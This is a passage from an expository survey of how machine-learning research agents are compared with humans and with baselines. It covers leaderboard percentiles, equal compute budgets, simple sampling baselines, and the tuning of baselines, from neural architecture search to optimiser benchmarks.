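On MLE-Dojo, an agent in 101st place out of 1,000 scores 0.899, so an agent that narrowly misses the top 100 still gets credit. The final score is the average of its scores on the public and private leaderboards. Of the eight models that Qiang and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. It ranked above 62% of human entries on an easier group of contests taken from MLE-bench, and above 38% to 43% on contests about tables, text and images. Each figure is the better of two runs. Agents also see their score and position after each submission, so they get more feedback than agents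 on MLE-bench.

Percentiles and medal rates can rank the same agents differently, and some researchers report both. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use medal rates on MLE-bench's easier contests and HumanRank on MLE-Dojo. They also explain that researchers can't simply shrink these benchmarks' datasets to save resources, because the human scores on the leaderboard would no longer apply.

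A leaderboard position, like an average rank, ignores the distance between scores. *AgentGA* (2026), which uses almost the same measure, warns that a tiny improvement can move an entry past many teams when scores are close together. This makes rebuilt test sets a bigger problem. With 1,000 test examples, chance alone can easily shift an accuracy of 80% by a point, which could move an entry hundreds of places in a crowded contest.

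The field also includes people who made little effort. Suppose 1,000 teams enter a contest, 400 of them submit one quick attempt, and an agent finishes 500th. Its HumanRank is 0.50. If the 400 casual teams all finished at the bottom, the agent beat only 100 of the 600 serious teams, and its score against them would be 0.17. *AgentGA* adds that the mix of serious and casual entrants varies between contests and that some entries come from automated tools. The same percentile can therefore mean different things in different contests.

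*Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (2024) compares its system, Agent K, only with the 7,311 Kaggle users who had entered at least three of the same contests, using a rating system similar to the one used in chess. Agent K ranked in the top 18%, slightly above the median user with Kaggle's Master title, which is one level below Grandmaster. The filter excludes people who tried Kaggle once and left, but it still includes regular users' half-hearted entries, and nobody knows how many hours those users spent on their other entries.

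### Guidance on reporting human baselines

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, developers who compare an AI with humans should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. They should also describe the conditions of the human test, give statistics on the results and report any important differences from the AI's test. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical. These requirements are not specific to chemistry or biology, so they would work equally well for research agents.

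In another field, the testing of models that answer questions about images, human baselines are often missing or incompletely reported. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports for 101 such benchmarks. Only 49 had a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit, so readers of the other 48 can't tell whether people had ten seconds or ten minutes per question.

METR's account of RE-Bench covers most of the list, including the experts' access to language models. Someone who compares an agent with a Kaggle leaderboard can report the number of teams and their scores, but not how the competitors were recruited or what conditions they worked under.

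## Re-running every method under one budget

A Kaggle leaderboard doesn't record the budgets its competitors used, and most published results don't either. Researchers who want to know whether an agent searches better than another method can run both themselves, with the same data, starting point, grading code and budget. The argument for doing so is that only a comparison matched in these ways can support a claim that one method is better.

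As with repeated attempts on RE-Bench, a method scores higher just by having more tries to choose from. If scores follow a bell curve and the same search is run with 10 attempts and then with 100, the best score from the second run will typically be about one standard deviation higher. If a results table listed the two runs under different names, readers would think the second was a better method.

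*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) points out that the same team of agents with the same tools scores higher when someone runs it several times and keeps the best result, so a gain that looks like the effect of a better design can come from more search. *AlphaLab* (2026), for example, reports that its system reached a 22% lower validation loss than a single attempt by the same language model, but many experiments should beat one attempt almost regardless of design. The paper's comparisons with simple iterative loops are more informative.

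The comparison needs a simple baseline as well as equal budgets. Elaborate systems may all score well because of something they share, such as a strong language model or a good starting program, and comparing them only with one another would not reveal this.

### The precedent in neural architecture search

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, pointed out that earlier NAS papers had allowed random search only a few evaluations or had made it train every network to the end. They let random search stop training poor networks early and gave it about as much compute as DARTS, a leading NAS method. On a text-prediction task, random search reached a perplexity of 56.4 (lower is better), against a published 56.3 for ENAS, a well-known NAS method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, its error was 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS. DARTS remained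 ahead, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 NAS papers from major conferences and couldn't have reproduced any of them exactly, because each lacked code, random seeds or tuning details.

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight NAS methods with an even weaker competitor, networks drawn at random from each method's own search space. For each method and each of five image datasets, they trained eight networks that the method had found and eight random ones, all with the same recipe. The method's networks were worse on average than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons, and better by more than 1% in only seven. People had designed the search spaces so well that almost any network in them worked. On CIFAR-10, 214 random networks from the DARTS space all scored between 96.2% and 97.6%.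 Changing the training recipe could add more than three points on that dataset, while the largest gain from searching was 0.69 points.

### Two simple baselines for program search

Gideoni and colleagues applied the same test to systems that evolve programs with language models. Their first baseline, independent sampling, sends a language model the same prompt many times, runs every program the model writes and keeps the best.

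The second, sequential sampling, works in rounds. The language model first writes 20 programs from the plain prompt, and the scaffold runs them all. For each new program in the next round, the scaffold randomly picks three of the programs that ran without crashing and adds them to the prompt with their scores. After ten rounds it starts again from nothing. Neither baseline therefore selects parents by fitness, which is the central idea of an evolutionary method. ShinkaEvolve, the main system they tested, has tens of adjustable settings, while sequential sampling has three and independent sampling has none.

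The last two columns of this table show how often each baseline matched or beat the elaborate system.

| Problems | Budget for each problem | Elaborate system | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical bounds | 20 dollars of model calls | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten Kaggle contests | 24 hours on one GPU | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten combinatorial optimisation problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

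On the mathematical bounds, sequential sampling won four problems, tied two and lost three. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so this doesn't prove that sequential sampling is better. But it does mean that anyone who claims the extra machinery helps at this budget needs to show evidence.

The results might differ with a larger budget. One of the nine problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. Both baselines found an arrangement of 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found one of 402, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593 with an undisclosed and probably much larger budget. But Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at larger budgets. They cite a later study of mathematical proofs in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

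The Kaggle contests came from MLE-bench, and all three methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro. First drafts of the programs almost never ran, so the researchers had to add a debugging step to both baselines. Sequential sampling and AIDE each reached medal level in five contests and the median human score in eight. Two equally good methods would split ten contests six to four, or more unevenly, about three-quarters of the time, so the result is best treated as a draw. Independent sampling did worse, reaching medal level in three contests. Some reuse of earlier programs therefore seems to help on these tasks, though AIDE's more careful way of choosing which ones to reuse may not add to the benefit.

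### When the search rewards lucky scores

In another experiment, the search methods designed scaffolds for answering questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. A scaffold might prompt a small language model for an answer, then for a check, and then for a correction. Each method scored its candidate scaffolds on the 30 questions from 2024, running each question three times, and the researchers tested the highest-scoring scaffolds on the 2025 questions.

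Every winner scored more than ten percentage points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that can't fully explain the drop, because a hand-written scaffold that asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer lost only about five points. This majority vote also beat all the searched scaffolds on the test questions. When Gideoni and colleagues re-scored the winners on the 2024 questions with ten repetitions, the validation scores fell too. A single run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 probability of beating a single run of the scaffold from independent sampling.

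They estimate that the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy would be about 2.2 points with three repetitions per question, and that reducing it to 0.5 points would take about 60 repetitions. With three repetitions, the highest score among 50 equally good scaffolds would be about five points too high through luck alone.

A method with a fixed number of evaluations must therefore divide them between trying new candidates and re-testing promising ones. Gideoni and colleagues recommend giving every candidate a quick test and re-testing only the top fifth, which they estimate costs half as much as testing everything thoroughly. With re-testing and a stricter selection rule, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. This scaffold was better than any the methods had picked on first scores alone, though the re-testing adds to the cost of the original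 search.

### Expert hints in the prompt

The circle-packing experiment shows how a detailed prompt can give one system an advantage that a budget does not measure. The task is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt states the best known sum, suggests placing larger circles in the centre and names a suitable software package for the optimisation. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three runs with a minimal prompt.

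Six runs are little evidence. If the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded anyway, all three runs with hints would be among the successes one time in five. Gideoni and colleagues also gave the expert prompt to their own baselines, and both got worse, with independent sampling falling from a total of 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.636 to 2.621. They suspect that someone wrote the hints after watching ShinkaEvolve make particular mistakes, in which case the hints would be of little use to a method that makes different ones. Giving every method the same prompt therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison if the prompt was written for one of them.

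### Tuning a small language model for 24 hours

Ferreira and colleagues' comparison is closer to what research agents usually do. It builds on autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits the training script of a language model with about 50 million parameters. Each trial trains the model for five minutes. Ferreira and colleagues took 14 settings from the script, including depth, batch size and several learning rates, and chose a range for each. The 24-hour limit covered training time on one GPU, and each of the nine methods ran with three seeds.

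The classical methods included the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which sorts past trials into good and bad and proposes settings that are common among the good ones and rare among the bad. They also included CMA-ES, which draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and moves it towards the trials that did well. In the hybrid method, a language model receives the state of CMA-ES and may replace its proposal in 30% of trials. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the seeds for selected results, in bits per byte (lower is better). It also includes later runs with Claude Opus 4.6.

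| Method | What it may change | Score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | The whole script | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | The whole script | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
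| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agent with Opus 4.6 still falls short of TPE. The difference between the two means is 0.0002, and its standard error is

√(0.0019² / 3 + 0.0027² / 3) ≈ 0.0019

The gap is therefore about a tenth of its standard error. With so few seeds, a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.0055 to either side of the measured difference, which is more than a third of either method's improvement over the starting script. Three seeds are too few to tell which method is better.

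The difference between TPE and the agent restricted to 14 settings is much clearer. The agent trails by 0.0136, about 12 standard errors, so this language model was a poor substitute for a classical optimiser when both had to work with the same settings. Its failure rate was low because it made tiny changes and stayed close to where it had started, not because it was skilled. The hybrid with Opus 4.6 leads TPE by 0.0029, a little over two standard errors. That is promising, but with three seeds per method it could still be chance.

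### Newer models on the same testbed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so the results for Opus 4.6 are already old. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a repeat with the newer models. It keeps Karpathy's testbed but changes the goal. Each search can run up to 100 experiments to reduce one of nine quantities, such as the number of parameters, the training time or the delay in generating text. A candidate must stay below 1.05 bits per byte, which is slightly worse than the starting script's score.

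Six agent systems used Opus 5, and TPE tuned a fixed set of settings. TPE had the worst result on all nine targets. The 2026 draw still stands, because TPE competed on validation loss there, and the new targets reward changes that a fixed set of settings may not allow. But that draw isn't good evidence that TPE keeps up with current agents in general.

A simple method again did well among the agents. Chen and colleagues included a plain sequential search that keeps one program, tries one change at a time and adopts the change if it helps. It came second with both language models, ranked by a chess-style rating over the nine targets. AutoScientists, which coordinates a team of agents, came first of six agent systems with Opus 5 but fifth with GPT-6 Astra, so testing it with only one of these models would have been misleading.

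Part of the drop may be due to unused budget. Every system could run up to 100 experiments per target. AutoScientists ran an average of 85 with Opus 5 but only 30 with GPT-6 Astra. Another system, Arbor, ran 15 with GPT-6 Astra, while sequential search used all 100. Stopping early is a fair reason to rank a system lower if the claim is about what it does when left alone with a budget. If the claim is about the quality of its ideas, the systems should be compared after the same number of experiments.

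### Which resource should be equal

Researchers who agree on equal budgets still have to choose a unit. Counting evaluations is simplest. *FML-bench* (2026) gives six agents the same language model and 100 steps on each of 18 tasks, and repeats everything three times. An earlier version of *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) also reported tokens and elapsed time, in total and per step, so readers can see whether one agent uses more tokens or time per step than another.

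Counting evaluations works well as a budget when each one uses about the same compute, but agents can often decide how long to train. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues fixed the total at 20 GPU-hours and varied the training time per candidate, which allowed 60 candidates at 20 minutes each or 12 at 100 minutes each. Under a loose quality limit, the short runs produced a model with about 123,000 parameters, while the longest runs produced one with 7.9 million that predicted text much better. If the researchers had matched the number of candidates instead, the longer runs would have received five times the compute.

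A budget also needs a rule for counting failed trials. In the comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, a trial that ran out of memory ended within 30 seconds and used little of the 24 hours. One method built around a language model made 629 trials, 61% of which failed this way, while the cautious agent with 14 settings made 289. Auto-Research Arena counts a full experiment as soon as the GPU starts work, even if the program then crashes. This penalizes methods that crash often much more heavily. It would probably not have changed the ranking in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison, since no method improved meaningfully after 300 trials.

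GPU-hours account for unequal training times but may leave out the time and money spent running the agent itself. Ferreira and colleagues didn't count the time their language models took to produce proposals. That is reasonable for comparing the quality of the proposals, but anyone using the system has to wait for the language model too. In *LLMZero* (2026), which uses a language model to plan the training of other language models, random search and grid search had about as many GPU-hours as the new system. A competing agent had to stop before 700 GPU-hours because its model calls cost 73 times as much as LLMZero's.

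*PrimeScientist* (2026) holds tokens equal across methods, including those spent on planning, but not elapsed time or processor hours. An agent could do well under this rule by writing short instructions for very long experiments. Matching elapsed time instead would favour methods that can run many attempts in parallel, such as independent sampling, over those that must wait for one result before trying the next.

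Money can combine all these costs, although prices change and differ between customers. Comparing costs in money also shows differences that other units hide. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system won 60 medals on MLE-bench with 3,054 dollars of model calls (about 51 dollars per medal), while Claude Code with Opus 4.8 won 55 with 38,370 dollars (about 698 per medal). The cheaper system also won more medals, so matching the spending would be unlikely to help Claude Code. If the more expensive system had won, we would have learned little about its design from its lead.

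*EvalResearchBench* (2026), in which agents build tests for language models, limits the agent to three hours, 100 dollars for its own model calls and 100 dollars for trying out the tests. Limiting all three stops an agent from saving on one resource by overspending on another. But one agent may run out of time while another runs out of money, and a ranking can't show which limit held each back.

The budget is best measured in the resource that a user would run out of first, which is GPU-hours when each training run takes days, or money for model calls when programs run in seconds. Researchers can then check whether the result depends on that choice. Gideoni and colleagues did this on the mathematical bounds by counting programs instead of dollars. Their baselines' chances of matching ShinkaEvolve fell only slightly, so the price of model calls doesn't explain the result.

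All these units leave out the work that developers do before the official run. A developer who runs an agent on a task, reads its mistakes and rewrites the prompt is also searching, and a week of this can improve the result more than the whole official budget does. The work of tuning the competing baseline is just as easy to overlook. Researchers could record the hours, but a simpler safeguard is to develop prompts on other tasks and freeze them before the comparison. If a prompt already contains hints for the task, running every method with that prompt and again with a minimal one would show how much of the lead comes from the hints.

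### Plotting scores against budget

Even with the right unit, a comparison at one budget can mislead, because the method that leads at a small budget may not lead at a larger one. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting the expected best score after one trial, two trials and so on, up to the number run. For random search, this requires no extra experiments.

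The calculation rests on a simple fact: the best of n trials is at most v only if all n trials are at most v. If a single trial V has probability P(V ≤ v) of scoring at most v, then n independent trials all do so with probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The probability that the best score is exactly v is the difference between two such terms, and averaging over the possible scores gives

expected best score after n trials = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

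Suppose four random trials scored 70%, 74%, 78% and 82%. The expected score after one trial is their mean, 76%. After two trials, the best score is 82% with probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. The probabilities for 78%, 74% and 70% are 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so the expected best score is 78.5%.

That estimate is slightly low because the formula can draw the same trial twice. Averaging the better score over the six possible pairs of different trials gives 79.3%. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula is biased and derived an unbiased alternative. The bias matters most when n is close to the number of trials run.

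Dodge and colleagues used their method to compare two ways of sorting sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, had the higher expected score with fewer than about ten trials, but a convolutional neural network overtook it with more. Two careful teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions because one had time for five trials and the other for fifty. In another comparison, as the time allowed grew from under two hours to ten days, the best way of representing words changed twice.

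*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* gives such a curve for a language model that suggests hyperparameter settings. The figures are cross-validation accuracies averaged over eight datasets and five seeds.

| Evaluations | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 88.7 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.1 | not run |
| TPE | 86.7 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| Random search | 83.7 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 89.2 | 90.0 |

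The language model was ahead after three evaluations, but its early lead came from the default configuration, which the program tried before calling the model. Against random search with the same start, the language model led by 0.20 points after two evaluations and trailed by 0.37 after twelve. On fresh test data, its final choice was no better than the default. This result comes from small tabular datasets and a modest model, Claude Haiku, so it may not carry over to stronger agents. The check is easy to copy because it only requires giving every method the same first attempt.

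The formula from Dodge and colleagues works for random search and independent sampling because their trials don't affect one another. An agent's tenth experiment depends on the first nine, so its curve has to come from repeating the whole search and averaging the best score so far at each point. That takes a lot of compute, but even a single recorded search shows how quickly a system reached its final score. On the training-time target with Opus 5, four of the systems in Auto-Research Arena ended with the same result, 270 seconds. One reached it after 12 experiments and another after 99, so with a limit of 20 experiments only the first of these two would have reached it.

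### What a fixed search space leaves out

TPE can only choose values for the settings it receives, whereas an agent that edits code can replace the optimiser, share weights between layers or try something nobody listed in advance. A comparison that confines both to 14 settings therefore removes what may be the agent's main advantage. The study by Ferreira and colleagues supports this objection, since the same Qwen model improved from 0.9904 to 0.9814 when it could edit the whole script.

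The fixed search space also reflects a good deal of human work. Its 14 settings came from a script Karpathy had already designed, and the researchers chose sensible ranges for them. The architecture was largely settled before TPE started.

Chen and colleagues' results show how much the freedom to edit code can help. All the agents in this table used Opus 5, and lower values are better.

| Target | Starting script | TPE | Six agent systems |
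|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 50.3 | 26.4 | 13.2 to 17.8 |
| Training text needed (millions of tokens) | 399 | 388 | 152 to 198 |
| Training time (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 210 to 270 |
| Peak training memory (GiB) | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

Some agents reduced the number of parameters by storing one block of layers and applying it eight times, with separately learned scaling at each depth. TPE could shrink the network but couldn't produce that structure. *AlphaLab* goes further, arguing that no single model or method is a natural baseline for its system, which reads papers, selects architectures and tunes them in one campaign.

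Methods with equal budgets can still have different search spaces. Ferreira and colleagues also let agents edit anything in the script, and with Opus 4.6 this approach tied with TPE. The two studies are compatible because their goals differed. Adjusting the ordinary settings of a well-designed script could produce good solutions when the goal was the lowest loss after five minutes, but the best solutions for a tiny model or very low memory use lay outside those settings.

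A lead over TPE supports the claim that, with this budget, an agent that can rewrite the code finds better solutions than a method that can only adjust settings. It doesn't show that the agent's scaffold searches well. Gideoni and colleagues separated the effect of the search space from that of the search method by changing the space and keeping the methods the same. When they capped the radius of each circle in the packing problem at 0.1, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached the maximum the restricted space allowed, a total of 2.514. The best packings without the cap total about 2.636.

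A test of the scaffold should give the simple method the same freedom as the elaborate one. In Auto-Research Arena, plain sequential search has that freedom, and it is much harder to beat than TPE. With Opus 5, the top-rated system beat sequential search on six of the nine targets. With GPT-6 Astra, the top-rated system was an evolutionary one called GEAR, which beat it on seven. Those leads may be real, but they are far smaller than the gap between the agents and TPE. Comparing against sequential search also controls for the language model's prior knowledge, which no unit of budget covers. Many of the agents' discoveries resemble published ideas, including recent work on reusing layers, that a language model may have learned in training. A simple search that uses the same model can also draw on those ideas, while TPE has no access to them.

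## Who tunes the baseline, and how much

Two methods with equal search budgets can differ greatly in how much they were tuned beforehand. An agent's developers may have spent weeks improving its prompts and starting code, while the baseline runs with settings chosen years ago for a different dataset. Changing the learning rate alone can change which of two networks looks better, so the size of an agent's lead depends partly on how much effort went into tuning the baseline.

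People who compare agents with published results rely on the tuning done by the baseline's original authors, who knew their method well and wanted it to succeed. Those who insist on equal budgets reply that these authors tuned the baseline for their own data and training length, so someone should tune it again on the new task, with as many trials as the agent gets. Both groups want a strong baseline, but they disagree about whether old settings still work on a new task and whether a team promoting its own agent will tune a competitor properly.

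### Old methods, tuned again

In several fields, an old method has turned out to be much better than its published scores. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retested the LSTM, a network design from 1997. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, most published LSTM results were perplexities between 69 and 83 (lower is better). A newer human design had reached 65.4, and a design found by NAS had reached 62.4. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom used an automatic tuner to adjust the learning rate and a few other settings, with about 1,500 trials for their best LSTM. After tuning, the LSTM reached 58.3, compared with 59.7 for the NAS design and 62.2 for the newer human design at equal size.

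That comparison slightly favours the LSTM, because Melis and colleagues tried it with one, two and four layers but tried the NAS design with only one. With one layer each, the scores were 59.5 and 59.7, a much smaller gap than the 1.0 or so they consider necessary for a reliable difference. So the LSTM had caught up with the NAS design on this dataset, but the evidence that it was better is weak.

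In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tried 100 random configurations of each of seven generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of image generator, on four datasets. No GAN was best on all four. WGAN GP had the best score on photographs of faces but the worst on handwritten digits. A weaker GAN could beat a stronger one if it was given many trials and the stronger one only a few. The settings recommended by the GANs' inventors were often poor on these datasets, so the researchers concluded that GANs needed to be tuned on each dataset.

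In metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together, many papers reported more than twice the accuracy of a 2006 method called contrastive loss. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) gave 14 methods the same network and 50 rounds of automatic tuning each, then trained each one ten times with its best settings. When they combined four trained networks, contrastive loss found a correct nearest match for 68.1% of bird photographs, the highest score of any method. On cars, the best newer method scored 85.5% and contrastive loss 81.8%, a real improvement but far smaller than the reported doubling.

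The low scores for contrastive loss seem to have come partly from a 2016 paper that proposed a competing method. Its version of contrastive loss used only a small part of the information in each batch of images, and most later papers copied its numbers instead of running the method themselves. The case for using published results relies on the original authors having done the tuning, so it is weaker when a copied baseline may come from a competitor's quick reimplementation.

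### Faster optimisers, or a slow baseline

The problem persists in research on optimisers, the rules that update a network's weights during training. AdamW has long been the usual choice for language models, but many papers have claimed that a newer optimiser trains them 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten alternatives against a carefully tuned AdamW.

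They measure speed by the amount of training text needed to reach the same loss:

speed-up = text AdamW needs ÷ text the new optimiser needs

If a poor learning rate doubles the amount of text AdamW needs, an optimiser that is no better than AdamW will appear twice as fast. Something close to this happened in several of the earlier papers, which used a training recipe borrowed from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model by changing only the learning rate in that recipe.

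The researchers tuned each optimiser starting near the settings from its original paper. They tried every value on a grid for one setting while keeping the others fixed, and adopted a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They then moved on to the next setting, and stopped when a full pass through the settings brought no further improvement. In one AdamW example, the loss fell from 3.298 to 3.263, mainly because of a longer warm-up (the period when the learning rate rises) and smaller batches.

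No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as this baseline, and the best ones were only about 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion parameters. The baseline in the paper that introduced Soap, one of the new optimisers, was tuned separately, and the paper's claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

A comparison can be unfair even when both methods use identical settings. The optimiser AdamW worked best with a weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small) of about 0.1, while another optimiser, Lion, needed about 0.6, so any shared value would put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

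Even careful tuning may not settle which method is best. In a separate comparison from the same year, Semenov and colleagues found that the optimisers Mars and AdEMAMix beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found Muon faster than Mars. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the much smaller batches in the Semenov team's most thoroughly tuned experiments. The Semenov team also used learning rates carried over from smaller models in its larger experiments. Both teams' rankings may be right for the batch sizes they used.

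### A lead that came from the default

A baseline can also be at a disadvantage because the competing system starts from a good configuration. The language model in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* got its early lead over classical search this way.

All methods searched the same space, which covered four types of model, including random forests and logistic regression. The researchers kept 30% of each of the eight datasets for a final test and scored each configuration by cross-validation on the other 70%. They gave Claude Haiku a description of the dataset, the best configuration so far and the history of attempts, and it proposed one new configuration at a time. Claude Haiku had 12 evaluations, while random search, TPE and a third classical method had 40.

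The default, a random forest with 100 trees, averaged 88.7%. Haiku's first proposal raised that average by 0.22 percentage points, and all its proposals together raised it by 0.40, but this gain disappeared on the final test data. Random search with the same default caught up with Haiku within five evaluations.

Haiku and TPE were too close to tell apart on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was a dataset on recognising types of vehicle, where the three classical methods scored between 79.8% and 82.4% on the test data, compared with 73.3% for Haiku and 73.5% for the default configuration. Haiku kept proposing configurations close to the default, and extending its search to 40 evaluations didn't help.

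The limit of 0.4 points applies to Haiku, and stronger models did better. The researchers repeated the experiment with seven language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max both reached 82.0% on the vehicle data, and their cross-validation average after 12 proposals was 89.9%, or 1.2 points above the default. Random search with the same default reached about 89.5% after 12 evaluations. The stronger models may therefore have had a small lead at that point, but it depends heavily on the vehicle data, without which all seven models had about the same test accuracy.

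The researchers recommend classical search with a sensible default instead of a language model. Their evidence supports this for Haiku, but much less clearly for the two best models. The comparison with a shared default was exact only for random search. For TPE, they treated the default as a minimum score and didn't let the method learn from it, so a full test might have scored TPE higher or lower.

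### One experiment against 101

*AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) has a much more obvious imbalance. As in Karpathy's autoresearch, its agent edits a training script in five-minute experiments. It learns from the results by reinforcement learning. The table shows scores in bits per byte (lower is better) after about eight GPU-hours.

| Method | Experiments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 1 | 2.847 |
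| Random search | 93 | 2.791 |
| GPT-4o agent without reinforcement learning | 88 | 2.734 |
| AutoResearch-RL | 101 | 2.681 |

The paper concludes that the system outperforms human experts, based on a comparison with a single training run of the hand-tuned script that the agent started from. Nobody gave a person eight GPU-hours to improve that script, and the paper doesn't report how much work originally went into it.

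Random search also beat the human baseline, by 0.056. The agent beat it by 0.166, so picking settings at random was enough to get about a third of the agent's lead. Comparing the agent with methods that ran a similar number of experiments gives a better idea of what it adds. It beat random search by 0.110 and the GPT-4o agent by 0.053.

Even those differences need independent confirmation. The paper lists "Claude AI" of DeepMind as an author, although Claude is Anthropic's model. It also describes changing the weights of Claude Sonnet 4, which aren't public. The table is poor evidence of what agents can do, though it illustrates unequal effort well.

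### Equal numbers of trials

The most direct remedy is to let every method, including the expert baseline, try the same number of configurations on the new task. The number has to be large enough to matter. If random search draws n configurations, the probability that at least one is among the best 5% of the search space is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

In a random search, the chance that at least one trial lands in the top 5% of configurations is 23% for five trials, 92% for 50 and 99% for 100. Giving every method five trials would treat them equally, but they might all still be badly tuned.

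Random search can't find the best value of a setting, such as the learning rate, if that value lies outside the chosen range, however many trials it runs. Giving every method the same number of trials also favours methods with few settings, because they have less to tune. Lucic and colleagues accept this because anyone who uses a method with many settings faces the same difficulty. That's reasonable for deciding which method to use with limited time, but less so for finding out how good a model each method can produce.

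The scoring rule can also put a baseline at a disadvantage even when it gets as many trials as the agents. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents and classical methods the same starting configuration and five trials on each of 30 tasks from research repositories. Its main results use only the fifth trial, but it also reports the best of the five. A score of 0 matches the starting configuration and 1 matches the repository's reference result.

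| Method | Fifth trial | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| TPE | −0.113 | 0.298 |
| Random search | −0.034 | 0.325 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 0.195 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 0.469 |

Random search ignores its earlier results, so its fifth trial is on average no better than its first. Anyone using it would keep the best configuration it found. Scored on that configuration, random search beat all six open-weight models in the test, including Qwen3-32B, and was too close to GPT-5.5 to tell which was better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had the highest score.

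Huai and colleagues chose the fifth trial to see whether agents keep their improvements. That's a sensible question about agents, but the choice makes random search and TPE look much weaker than they are in normal use.

### Tuning by the baseline's authors or by the agent

A baseline's inventors could tune it for the new comparison themselves, which would answer the main objection to copying their old results. But they may not have time, and they would need the same data and compute as the agent.

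Using the settings from the baseline's original paper takes no effort, but it can make the baseline perform much worse. Melis and colleagues took a single-layer LSTM with settings tuned for Penn Treebank and trained it on WikiText-2, another collection of English text. It reached a perplexity of 83.2. An LSTM of the same size and depth reached 69.1 after tuning on WikiText-2 itself. This gap is bigger than the differences between the three network designs they compared on that dataset. If the baseline's authors can't do the tuning, they could at least recommend a range for someone else to search for each setting.

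The agent could tune the baseline too. It would get two runs with equal budgets, one in which it may redesign the network and one in which it may change only the baseline's training recipe. The difference between the two results would show how much the new design adds. The molecular study's runs without architectural changes work much like this.

However, an agent that designs networks well may tune them poorly. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, an agent limited to 14 settings did much worse than TPE with the same settings. If that agent had tuned the baseline, its redesigned network would have been compared with a weak baseline. Running TPE on the baseline as well would guard against this.

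### Tuning by a third party

In AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, no one with an interest in the result does the tuning. Under the rules in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), entrants submit an algorithm and the organisers measure how quickly it trains several networks to a target score. Entrants can't adapt it to particular tasks by hand.

There are two sets of tuning rules. Under external tuning, the submitter specifies one range of settings for all tasks. The organisers sample a fixed number of configurations from it and count the fastest one on each task. Under self-tuning, the algorithm must do any tuning itself during the timed run. In the first competition, described in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), the organisers repeated the procedure five times and used the median time.

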